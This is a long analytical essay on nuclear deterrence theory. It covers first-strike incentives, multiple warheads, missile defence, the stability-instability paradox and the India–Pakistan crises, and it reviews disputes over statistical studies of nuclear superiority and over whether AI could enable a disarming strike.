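Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the problem to three outcomes for each government: no all-out war, striking first and being struck first. Call their costs $N$, $F$ and $S$, and let $q$ be the government's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting has an expected cost of $(1-q)N + qS$, so striking first looks better when

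$$q > \frac{F-N}{S-N}.$$

If a government counts peace as no loss, striking first as a loss of 30 and being struck first as a loss of 100, it does better to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 30% likely. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If the other side then moves its weapons into silos and submarines, so that they survive a first strike and can be used to retaliate, the loss from striking first might rise to 90. The threshold would then be 90%, giving a frightened government much more reason to wait.

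| Situation | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy's forces are exposed | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The enemy's forces can survive | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Exposed enemy forces, and a smaller war going badly | 10 | 30 | 100 | 22% |
| The enemy adds more exposed missiles | 0 | 32 | 130 | 25% |

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough by striking first for fear to make it attack. A smaller war that is going badly weakens this stability by making peace less attractive, as the third row shows. If peace meant a loss of 30, the government would have reason to strike even if it felt quite safe from attack.

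The last row is based on Ellsberg's example of American missiles in Europe. Around 1960 the United States put about 100 Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. They stood in the open and were slow to launch, so few would have survived a Soviet attack, and they added little to the retaliation the Soviet Union would face if it struck first. But they could have done great damage in an American first strike, which gave Soviet leaders more to fear from waiting. Ellsberg had the same objection to Kahn's idea of protecting allies with a strong first-strike force, because such a force gives the enemy more reason to attack the United States itself.

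In 1959, Wohlstetter and Rowen imagined an especially dangerous case in which Soviet leaders might have to choose between striking first, which would lead to ten million Soviet deaths in retaliation, and waiting, which would risk an American strike that killed 150 million. If they considered only the expected number of Soviet deaths, they would favor striking first once they thought the chance of an American strike was above about 7%.

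Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose each government sees a 10% chance that the other will attack for its own reasons, and adds half of the fear it believes the other side has. Its estimate rises from 10% to 15%, then 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If it adds 70% of the other side's fear, the estimate settles at about 33%, and both governments pass the 30% threshold though neither has moved a weapon. Schelling found that rational players do not automatically compound their fears in this way, but can if both rely on warning systems that sometimes give false alarms.

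Historically, governments seem to have been slower to strike than the model implies. The political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack. One was the war of June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in one morning. Pre-emptive wars have been rare even when striking first offered a military advantage that large.

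### Several warheads on one missile

Suppose an attacker needs to aim two warheads at each silo to be reasonably sure of destroying the missile inside. A country with 100 single-warhead missiles cannot disarm a rival with 100 silos, because it has enough warheads for only 50. But 20 missiles with ten warheads each carry 200 warheads, enough for all 100 silos.

Those 20 missiles are also tempting targets, since the rival needs only 40 warheads to aim two at each silo. If each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo, a silo targeted by two has a 9% chance of surviving. An attack then produces the following results.

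| Each side starts with | Warheads the attacker fires | Warheads the attacker keeps | Warheads the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 100 | 0 | about 55 |
| 20 missiles with ten warheads each | 40 | 160 | about 18 |

An attacker whose missiles each carry one warhead disarms itself by striking its rival's missiles. If each missile carries several warheads, the attacker can destroy most of its rival's force while keeping most of its own, so both sides have reason to fire early in a crisis. Multiple warheads add less to this incentive when they are on submarines at sea, because the submarines are hard to find.

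The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, which gave both superpowers a reason to load more onto each missile. The United States later put 50 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, into silos. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who became a RAND analyst, thought that putting these missiles in silos made a first strike more tempting. In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he nevertheless praises the presidential commission that argued for the missiles, calling its paper a masterpiece for its purpose, which was to find a politically acceptable rationale.

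The United States has since moved to a single warhead on each land-based missile. The 2010 review of US nuclear policy proposed this to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013), and the Air Force finished removing the extra warheads in 2014. Russia and China still have land-based missiles with several warheads, and since New START expired no treaty prevents the United States from putting the extra warheads back on its missiles.

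### Arms races and the security dilemma

Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons in response to the other. It is hard to achieve because of what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. A government that buys missiles to protect itself also makes its rival less safe. The rival cannot be sure what the missiles are for, so it buys more of its own. The first government then feels threatened in turn, and both end up spending a great deal without becoming safer.

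The dilemma is milder when weapons for retaliation look different from weapons for a first strike. The early Polaris missiles, for example, were accurate enough to hit a city but not a silo, so Soviet missile crews had little to fear from them. It also helps if protection costs less than attack. If an attacker needs two single-warhead missiles to threaten each silo, its rival can offset two new missiles by adding one silo. If each missile carries ten warheads, one new missile can threaten five silos, which puts pressure on the silos' owner to respond.

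Slowing an arms race does not always make a crisis safer. Schelling pointed out that a limit on missiles could make a surprise attack easier. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy can expect to cut them to 100 by firing 200 of its own. If the country has 400, the enemy needs 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs 2,400. The example assumes that each missile carries one warhead and that the country always needs 100 survivors, but it gives arms negotiators good reason to ask how many missiles would survive an attack before they agree to a low total.

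### An index of the temptation to strike

In the late 1980s Kent and a younger RAND colleague, David Thaler, tried to quantify these dangers. Their RAND report *First-Strike Stability* (1989) defines the term as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. The concept is narrower than crisis stability because it considers only the two sides' forces and leaves out stress, bad information and misread intentions.

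Kent and Thaler estimated how much of what each side valued a war would destroy, including its population and war industry. Each side's cost was

$$C = D_{\text{own}} + 0.3\,(1 - D_{\text{enemy}}),$$

where $D$ is the share destroyed. The second term means that a government also counts it as a cost if its enemy escapes damage, but cares much less about this than about its own losses. If each side loses 70%, the cost to each is $0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.79$. They then divided each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiplied the two ratios:

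$$\text{index} = \frac{C^{\text{US}}_{\text{first}}}{C^{\text{US}}_{\text{second}}} \times \frac{C^{\text{Soviet}}_{\text{first}}}{C^{\text{Soviet}}_{\text{second}}}.$$

An index of 1 means that neither side would reduce its costs by striking first, and 0 means that at least one side could strike first at no cost. Suppose whoever strikes first loses 60% and whoever strikes second loses 80%. The cost is 0.66 for striking first and 0.92 for striking second, so each side's ratio is about 0.72 and the index is 0.51. If better-protected forces raise the first striker's losses to 75%, the index rises to 0.86.

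Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, had already found that the superpowers' forces gave neither side much reason to strike first. They also found that cutting the number of weapons could increase the incentive to strike first, because how a country bases its weapons matters more than how many it has. For instance, a treaty that reduced the number of missile submarines without raising the share at sea would leave each side with fewer warheads that the other could not find. Another finding was that cheating on a treaty could improve stability if the other side knew that hidden missiles existed but not where they were. Kent describes this result as "rather shocking", and the team chose not to emphasise it.

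Many officials found it hard to accept that the enemy's safety could be good for the United States. Around 1985, a government working group criticised one of Kent's arms control proposals because it allowed, and even encouraged, the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. The group deleted this criticism only after Kent protested vigorously.

Kent also argued that leaders should see sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert early in a crisis as stabilising, because this protects those forces. The calculation supports him, but the other side may not know that the alert is defensive. An alert can raise the threshold for striking but also make the enemy think an attack is more likely, and the index does not include this second effect. In a separate study published by RAND in 1989, the analyst Paul Davis tried to fill this gap by modelling how leaders might reason their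 way to a first strike.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

A missile defence that can stop 100 warheads hardly matters to an enemy that can fire 1,500. But if a first strike has already cut the enemy's force to 100 warheads, the same defence can stop all of them. The enemy may therefore see the defence as part of a plan for a first strike, whatever its owner intends.

Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk considered a hypothetical case in which the United States had 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union had 7,000, and each side could shoot down 3,800. If the Soviet Union struck first, aiming at American silos, the United States would have 3,800 warheads left, most of them on submarines, and Soviet defences could stop them all. If the United States struck first with everything it had, 1,200 warheads would get through. The Soviet Union could escape missile damage only by striking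 first, so in Ellsberg's terms even a slight fear of attack would justify a first strike. The example leaves out bombers, which Kent thought the United States would need to rely on heavily while both sides were building defences.

*First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide defences generally made a first strike more tempting. The danger was greatest at intermediate levels of defence, when each side could stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack. It was low when neither side had defences and when both had nearly perfect ones. A senior official in President Reagan's missile defence programme once told Kent, "This is where we want to be," while pointing near the most dangerous point on a chart of this relationship.

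The index was also fairly high when only one side had a strong defence, because the other side would suffer badly whether it struck first or second. That other side would hardly feel safe, and would probably start building missiles. The index helps detect a temptation to strike, but a high score does not mean that both sides will accept the situation.

The case for missile defence starts from what happens if deterrence fails. In 1983 Reagan asked why Americans should rely on the threat of retaliation for their survival when they might be able to stop the missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had made a similar point in 1967, saying that defences against attack were not a cause of the arms race. A modest defence could stop an accidental launch or a few missiles from a small nuclear state, and Kent and Thaler accepted that it might not alarm the other superpower. Defending silos is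 easier to justify than defending cities, because it protects the ability to retaliate.

The main practical objection to missile defences is their cost. In a 1964 study for the Pentagon, Kent found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defence by adding weapons, and would spend less than the defence cost. This finding helped shift American policy towards protecting the country's retaliatory forces. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

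President Trump ordered a much larger missile shield in January 2025, now called Golden Dome. The United States already had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended mainly for North Korean missiles. The new system is also meant to defend against Russian and Chinese missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said it would take about three years. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

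Russia and China jointly called the American plan for a missile shield deeply destabilising. The order also calls for protecting the American ability to retaliate, which is the least alarming use of a shield, but the shield is meant to defend the whole country as well. A shield that could stop a large Russian attack seems a long way off. China has a much smaller force and more reason to worry about a partial shield. Both governments have to plan their forces years ahead, so they may respond to what the shield could become. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

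### The stability-instability paradox

Making nuclear war less likely may make smaller wars more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable the balance at lower levels of violence will be. If both sides are sure that nobody will start a nuclear war, they have less reason to fear starting a conventional one.

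In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur (2005) noticed that writers on South Asia were using the stability-instability paradox to make two opposite arguments. Some said India and Pakistan kept fighting because nuclear escalation was unlikely, and others said they kept fighting because it was a real danger. The two arguments lead to different predictions when the weaker country wants to change the border.

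| | Escalation seems unlikely | Escalation seems a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger country | Can use its full conventional strength | Holds back |
| The weaker country | Is afraid to start a fight | Can start a small one and expect a limited reply |

Snyder's argument belongs in the first column, and it suited Cold War Europe. NATO feared that the Soviet Union, with the larger army, would invade once it stopped believing American nuclear threats. Kapur thinks South Asia belongs in the second column. Pakistan wants to take Kashmir from India but has a much smaller army, so it needs India to fear nuclear war. Robert Powell's 2015 model of brinkmanship supports this reasoning by showing how a weaker but more determined state can turn a contest of strength into one of resolve. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) combines another model with data on nuclear states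 and finds that strong incentives to strike first sharply reduce conventional war, as Snyder would have expected.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. They occupied a strip of mountain territory about 150 kilometres long and 8 to 12 kilometres deep. India attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but kept its forces on its own side of the line even though this made the fighting harder. More than 1,000 people died in battle before Pakistan, under heavy American pressure, agreed in July to withdraw.

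Pakistan's boldness and India's restraint both fit the second column, but the reasons for the restraint are disputed. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) compares two accounts. Kapur quotes India's army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. If that was the main reason, nuclear weapons explain less of India's behaviour than Kapur's theory suggests. Šumit Ganguly, another specialist on South Asia, thinks an angry public and an approaching election would have outweighed foreign opinion, and infers that Indian leaders held back because they feared escalation. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also credits nuclear caution. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can show which account is right.

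India was less restrained in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, well inside Pakistan, in India's first air strike across the Line of Control since 1971. India said it had killed many militants, but satellite images showed the buildings still standing. Pakistan replied the next day with strikes near Indian military posts, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Pakistan released the pilot two days later, and the crisis eased.

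The fighting went further in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir that it called militant bases, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan said it shot down at least five Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. Both sides then launched drones and missiles at each other. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired at Indian bases in return. Reports spread that its nuclear command authority would meet, but the defence minister denied this. A ceasefire began that day. By the two governments' early counts, more than 70 people had died in four days.

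Kapur's reading explains Kargil better than the later crises. India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed one site in Pakistan in 2019, and hit air bases across Pakistan in 2025. Indian leaders seem to have decided that limited strikes would not bring a nuclear reply, which is closer to Snyder's original argument. But neither country sent an army across the border in 2019 or 2025, and fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, expects this pattern to continue in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, with no all-out war but more attacks, retaliation and risk of escalation. Sood adds that the two governments tend not to use their established channels for talks during crises.

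Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the paradox to explain why nuclear-armed India and Pakistan have had small clashes and not a large war. But the two countries had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons. Showing that the weapons caused more small clashes requires estimating how much fighting there would have been without them.

### Counting the wars

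In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus tested the paradox with data on pairs of states over many years. He found that two nuclear states were far less likely than other pairs to fight a war, but more likely to have smaller armed disputes, as Snyder had predicted.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and computer code. In the original results, pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which Bell and Miller (2013) trace to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

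A figure in the millions usually appears when one group in the data has no wars at all. The standard statistical model then has no finite best estimate, and the software may stop at an enormous number based on very little evidence. Suppose ordinary pairs of states fight one war in every 2,000 years of observation, and researchers have 1,000 such years for nuclear pairs. If nuclear weapons had no effect, the researchers should expect half a war on average, and they would see none about 61% of the time. If they count Kargil as a war, the nuclear pairs have twice the ordinary rate, so with this few cases the coding of a single conflict can reverse the result.

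The finding on smaller disputes changed for a different reason. Some nuclear rivals, including India and Pakistan, had fought often before they had the bomb. Once Bell and Miller accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts, nuclear pairs were no more prone to minor clashes than other pairs. States with nuclear weapons did have more low-level conflicts with states that had none. Bell and Miller think this is because nuclear states take on wider interests and quarrel with new opponents, not because their weapons protect them when they attack stronger opponents.

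Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies compare nuclear rivals with thousands of pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that have no reason to fight. Instead, for each of three rivalries, they combined other pairs of states with a similar record of conflict into an artificial counterpart. India and Pakistan fought more than their counterpart after 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith count both as nuclear powers. China and India did not fight more than theirs, and neither did North Korea and the United States.

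Only one of the three cases therefore supports the paradox, and its support is uncertain. The insurgency in Kashmir began in the late 1980s, partly because of rigged elections and Indian misrule, so it could account for much of the extra fighting. This evidence suggests that Snyder's paradox is more a danger for particular rivals than a general law.

Earlier studies may also have counted the wrong kind of conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Pakistan has armed and trained militants in Kashmir for decades, and a count of clashes between the Indian and Pakistani armies would miss much of that violence.

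## Whether nuclear superiority brings any advantage

Researchers have also used statistics to test whether a state gains anything by having more nuclear weapons than its rival. Jervis, building on Brodie, argued that it gains nothing once each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. Kahn thought a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war could take more risks and make more believable threats. Wohlstetter distrusted simple counts of weapons, but he also thought the balance mattered, because it affects how risky an attack would be. The disagreement is partly about how states bargain when both can retaliate, and partly about whether retaliation has ever been as certain as Jervis assumed.

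### How a larger arsenal could help

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig tried to combine the two views in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He started from Schelling's idea that nuclear crises are contests in taking risks. A state with more weapons expects to lose less if war comes, so it can accept a higher risk of war, and its opponent is more likely to give way. This could be true even if neither side can escape retaliation.

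The effect may be small. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state with enough extra weapons to reduce its losses in a disaster by a fifth would accept a risk of about 11% instead of 9%. That difference is enough to decide a crisis between two states that care equally about the outcome. But the advantage disappears if the rival without the extra weapons values winning a quarter more, at 12.5 instead of 10, because it will then also accept a risk of about 11%.

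Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has long defended the Jervis view, doubts that leaders would see even this much difference. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, he objects that Kroenig measures advantage partly by counting the cities and people each side would lose. A president who expects to lose the country's largest cities may not be much reassured that the enemy would lose more.

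### Two studies with opposite results

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear states from 1950 to 2001, drawn from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records how each crisis ended for each participant. He counted a state as the winner if it achieved its basic goals, and counted a compromise, stalemate or defeat as a failure. States with larger arsenals won significantly more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that they were more than ten times as likely as their opponents to achieve their goals.

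Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence. In Sechser's dataset of demands backed by a threat of force, nuclear states got their way about 20% of the time and other states more than 30%. Having more nuclear weapons than the target did not help either.

They explain this by the difference between what nuclear weapons can do and what states usually demand. Pakistan cannot take Kashmir by destroying it. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but carrying out the threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps a war, for territory it has lived without for decades. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann add that leaders could in principle overcome this problem through brinkmanship, but that they dislike giving up control and rarely try it.

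| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One state facing one nuclear rival in a crisis | One state threatening another to make it comply |
| Size | 52 observations, from 26 pairs of states | 210 threats, involving 242 pairs of states, 1918–2001 |
| Success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target complies without a major fight |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear states against non-nuclear ones |
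| Result | The larger arsenal wins more often | Nuclear states do no better |

The two studies mostly count different events. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China held military exercises to discourage Taiwan from moving towards independence, and the United States sent warships. Kroenig counts the crisis as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann regard it as at most a success for deterrence, since the United States was not trying to make China give anything up. The Congo crisis of 1964 also counts as an American victory, over the Soviet Union, because American aircraft carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages and Moscow protested. Sechser and Fuhrmann object because Washington made no threat against the Soviet Union and Moscow conceded nothing.

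Both results could therefore be correct. A larger arsenal might help a state resist demands but not make them, and only Kroenig's data would show this.

### How well the numbers hold up

Sechser and Fuhrmann noted in a blog debate that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin toss. The comparison is misleading, because their own table shows that eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The inferior side won only two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975. But seven of the superior side's ten wins were American, and the United States had many other advantages. Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, though 20 crises are very few for separating the effects of several kinds of power.

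Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and raised a more serious criticism. Each pair of states appears twice in the data, once from each side, and if one side wins the other usually loses, so the 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the observations into pairs, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26.

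Correcting the error raised the p-value, the probability of finding so strong a pattern if superiority made no difference, from 0.003 to 0.039. A method better suited to small samples raised it to 0.072, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The result still leans toward Kroenig's claim, but it is much weaker than he reported. It disappeared when the researchers left out Britain and France, which were American allies and hardly independent cases. The researchers also questioned some of the coding. The dataset counted France as a nuclear participant in 1961 with an arsenal of zero, and estimates of India's arsenal around 2000 ranged from almost nothing to 90 weapons. A secure second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than the larger arsenal did, but the researchers warned against relying heavily on any result from so few cases.

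Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset just as strongly. In their main results, neither conventional strength nor the stakes predicted whether a threat would work. In some of their additional tests, weaker states did better than stronger ones. Kroenig found this so implausible that he blamed the data.

A less damaging explanation is that strong states may fail often because they demand more. In an example on the blog Duck of Minerva, one state demands 90% of whatever is in dispute and another demands 30%. If each succeeds half the time, the first gains three times as much on average. This explanation answers Kroenig's criticism of the dataset, but it also means that a low success rate cannot show that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion.

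### The few cases that matter

Most of the events in both datasets had little to do with nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that came with an actual nuclear threat, open or implied. They judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. That is a success rate of 30%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

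Downes and Glaser also explain how the balance of weapons might matter without predicting who wins. Leaders can usually see the balance before a crisis starts, and those who dislike their chances stay out or give in early. The states that remain are fairly evenly matched in power and determination, so the result depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. The exception is a threat the target did not expect, such as the one to Japan, which had not known the bomb existed. But they do not think having more weapons helps when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack.

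In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), Richard Betts used government records, rather than counts of outcomes, to study crises in which American and Soviet leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons, including those over Korea, Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and the Middle East. He concluded that American presidents were not consciously bluffing but had not prepared themselves for what would happen if a threat failed. He also argued that American superiority had not made threats safe even in the 1950s, since officials already feared Soviet bombers. Threats continued after the Soviet Union caught up. In October 1973 the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to discourage Moscow from sending troops to the Middle East. Betts's cases fit neither theory well, because leaders were nervous even with a large advantage and made threats even without one.

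The Cuban missile crisis is the case each side most wants as evidence. McNamara later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300, but that even this advantage did not make a first strike usable. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, accept that the United States had no military reason to use nuclear weapons first. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) disputes this, citing both the forces available and what American officials thought at the time. Specialists disagree about the nuclear balance even in the crisis they know best, so it is hard to have much confidence in a regression that treats that crisis as two of 52 observations.

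### Was retaliation ever certain?

Jervis's view applies only if both sides can retaliate. Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that Soviet retaliation was less certain than most people assumed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet missile submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. American listening devices on the seabed could detect them there, and attack submarines could follow them. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine for more than six weeks.

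The Soviet Union responded with quieter submarines and with longer-range missiles that it could fire from protected waters near home. The United States never came close to being able to sink every Soviet submarine and destroy the land-based missiles at the same time. But Soviet officials had reason to worry about their forces, which helps explain why they kept building more.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought Russia's position had become much worse by 2006. In *The End of MAD?* they modelled a surprise American attack on Russian forces, which had shrunk and decayed since the Soviet collapse. Submarines seldom left port, and most mobile missiles stayed in their garrisons. In the model, the attack destroyed all of Russia's long-range weapons, even with moderately less accurate American missiles or stronger Russian silos. But the result depends on catching Russia unprepared. Russia could spoil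 the attack by launching on warning, or by sending a few submarines to sea and dispersing some of its launchers during a crisis.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear weapons everywhere easier to destroy. It estimated that an American submarine warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance in 2017. If an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 100 silos, about 83 silos survive at the 1985 rate and four at the 2017 rate. Drones, radar satellites and faster data processing were also making mobile weapons harder to hide.

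Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter replied to this line of thinking in a 2016 article, arguing that China could keep enough weapons safe to do the United States enormous damage, whatever Washington spent on counterforce. If an attack destroyed 97% of a force of 600 warheads, 18 would remain. Glaser and Fetter also thought that being able to reduce the damage somewhat would add little to American bargaining power, and that preparing to do so would press both sides to fire early in a crisis. Green, Long and Kroenig disputed their case in 2017. The disagreement is about more than the figures, since Kahn would have said that saving tens of millions of people is worth a great deal, and Glaser and Fetter could agree but still doubt that it would make a president willing to risk the war.

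### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, addressed this question in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they explain why they expect nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals by the mid-2030s.

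Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost. He thinks disarming strikes have been impractical because they would require far too many satellites, drones and interceptors, and that AI could make this equipment ten times cheaper by doing most of the intellectual work. As evidence he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching the product. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects some of that cut because many components are expensive mainly to design and test, but he gives little evidence for the full tenfold saving.

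The dispute over submarines is about whether sensors can find and track them underwater. Winter-Levy stresses that seawater blocks most radar and that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Pimpale proposes radar satellites that detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers that he says could find even a stationary one at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Laser light weakens quickly with depth. If clear water removes 3% of the light per metre, about 5% is left after travelling down 50 metres and back, but only about five millionths is left after travelling down 200 metres and back.

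The attacker must also track a submarine after finding it, because at a quiet 5 knots it could be anywhere within about 2,800 square nautical miles six hours later. Pimpale proposes following it with underwater drones, but Winter-Levy doubts that enough drones could stay at sea and communicate without revealing their positions. The defender can also use decoys and jamming. The attacker has to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time, and even with a 95% chance of destroying each of five, it would have almost a one-in-four chance of missing at least one.

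Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy accepts that AI is good at picking out trucks in huge numbers of satellite images. The remaining dispute is over whether an attacker can keep every launcher in view until its weapons arrive. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, and covering that area would take at least 44 warheads if each destroyed everything within 3 kilometres. Pimpale thinks missiles fired on low paths from nearby submarines could arrive in ten minutes. The launcher could then be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres, and eight warheads would be enough. Lalwani replies that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, tunnels and dummy launchers, and could attack the satellites in a crisis. These measures do not require the defender to match the attacker's AI.

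Silos cannot be hidden, and modern missiles are accurate enough to destroy most of them. The missiles inside are safe only if the government launches them before the attack lands, so an attacker has to disrupt the warning or the launch order. The two sides come closest to agreeing on this point. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright but might use AI to find flaws it could exploit to confuse or delay the system, and points to the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model has discovered. Winter-Levy also considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems.

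But the American system alone has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker cannot rehearse against the real network without risking discovery, which could start a war. Retaliation may not need a working headquarters. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

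Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Pimpale imagines interceptors falling in price from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, which would make defence cheaper than attack. Winter-Levy's main objection is that the defence has to tell warheads from decoys in space, using data that the enemy will try to corrupt. At Pimpale's prices, if each missile releases nine convincing decoys, the defence has to fire ten interceptors, which together cost as much as the missile even if none misses. A defence based in orbit costs more still, because most of its interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon or a bomb smuggled into a port.

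An attacker would need all of these methods to work on the same day, without having tested them together. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon. She and Winter-Levy have the stronger argument on present evidence, at least while the defender has time to respond. They concede that very sudden progress in AI could change this, and Pimpale worries most about a sudden lead. But satellites, drones and interceptors take time to build even when they are easy to design, and a rival would see many of them being deployed.

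Pimpale expects governments that fear losing their deterrent to build more weapons, rely more on launching on warning and perhaps sabotage the leading country's AI projects. They could do this years before a disarming strike was possible, and even if one never became possible.

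## Whether leaders and organisations are as controlled as the theory assumes

A government that plans to launch on warning may have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Deterrence then depends on leaders who judge the situation correctly and on organisations that pass on accurate information and do only what their orders allow. Political scientists who studied crises and military records found that both often fail to do this.

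### What leaders want to believe

Robert Jervis, who argued that secure retaliation makes leaders careful, also wrote the standard work on how they misunderstand each other. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he showed that leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They tend to see an opponent's actions as more coordinated than they are, and they assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. A government that thinks this way may treat a rival's defensive alert as a threat without expecting its own alert to alarm the rival.

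In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined why challengers attack despite credible threats. Lebow and Stein found that challengers often attacked because of their own troubles, such as unrest at home or a fear that their position was getting worse, whereas deterrence theorists usually blame a defender who looked weak or undecided. Leaders who think they have to attack may also persuade themselves that the attack will succeed.

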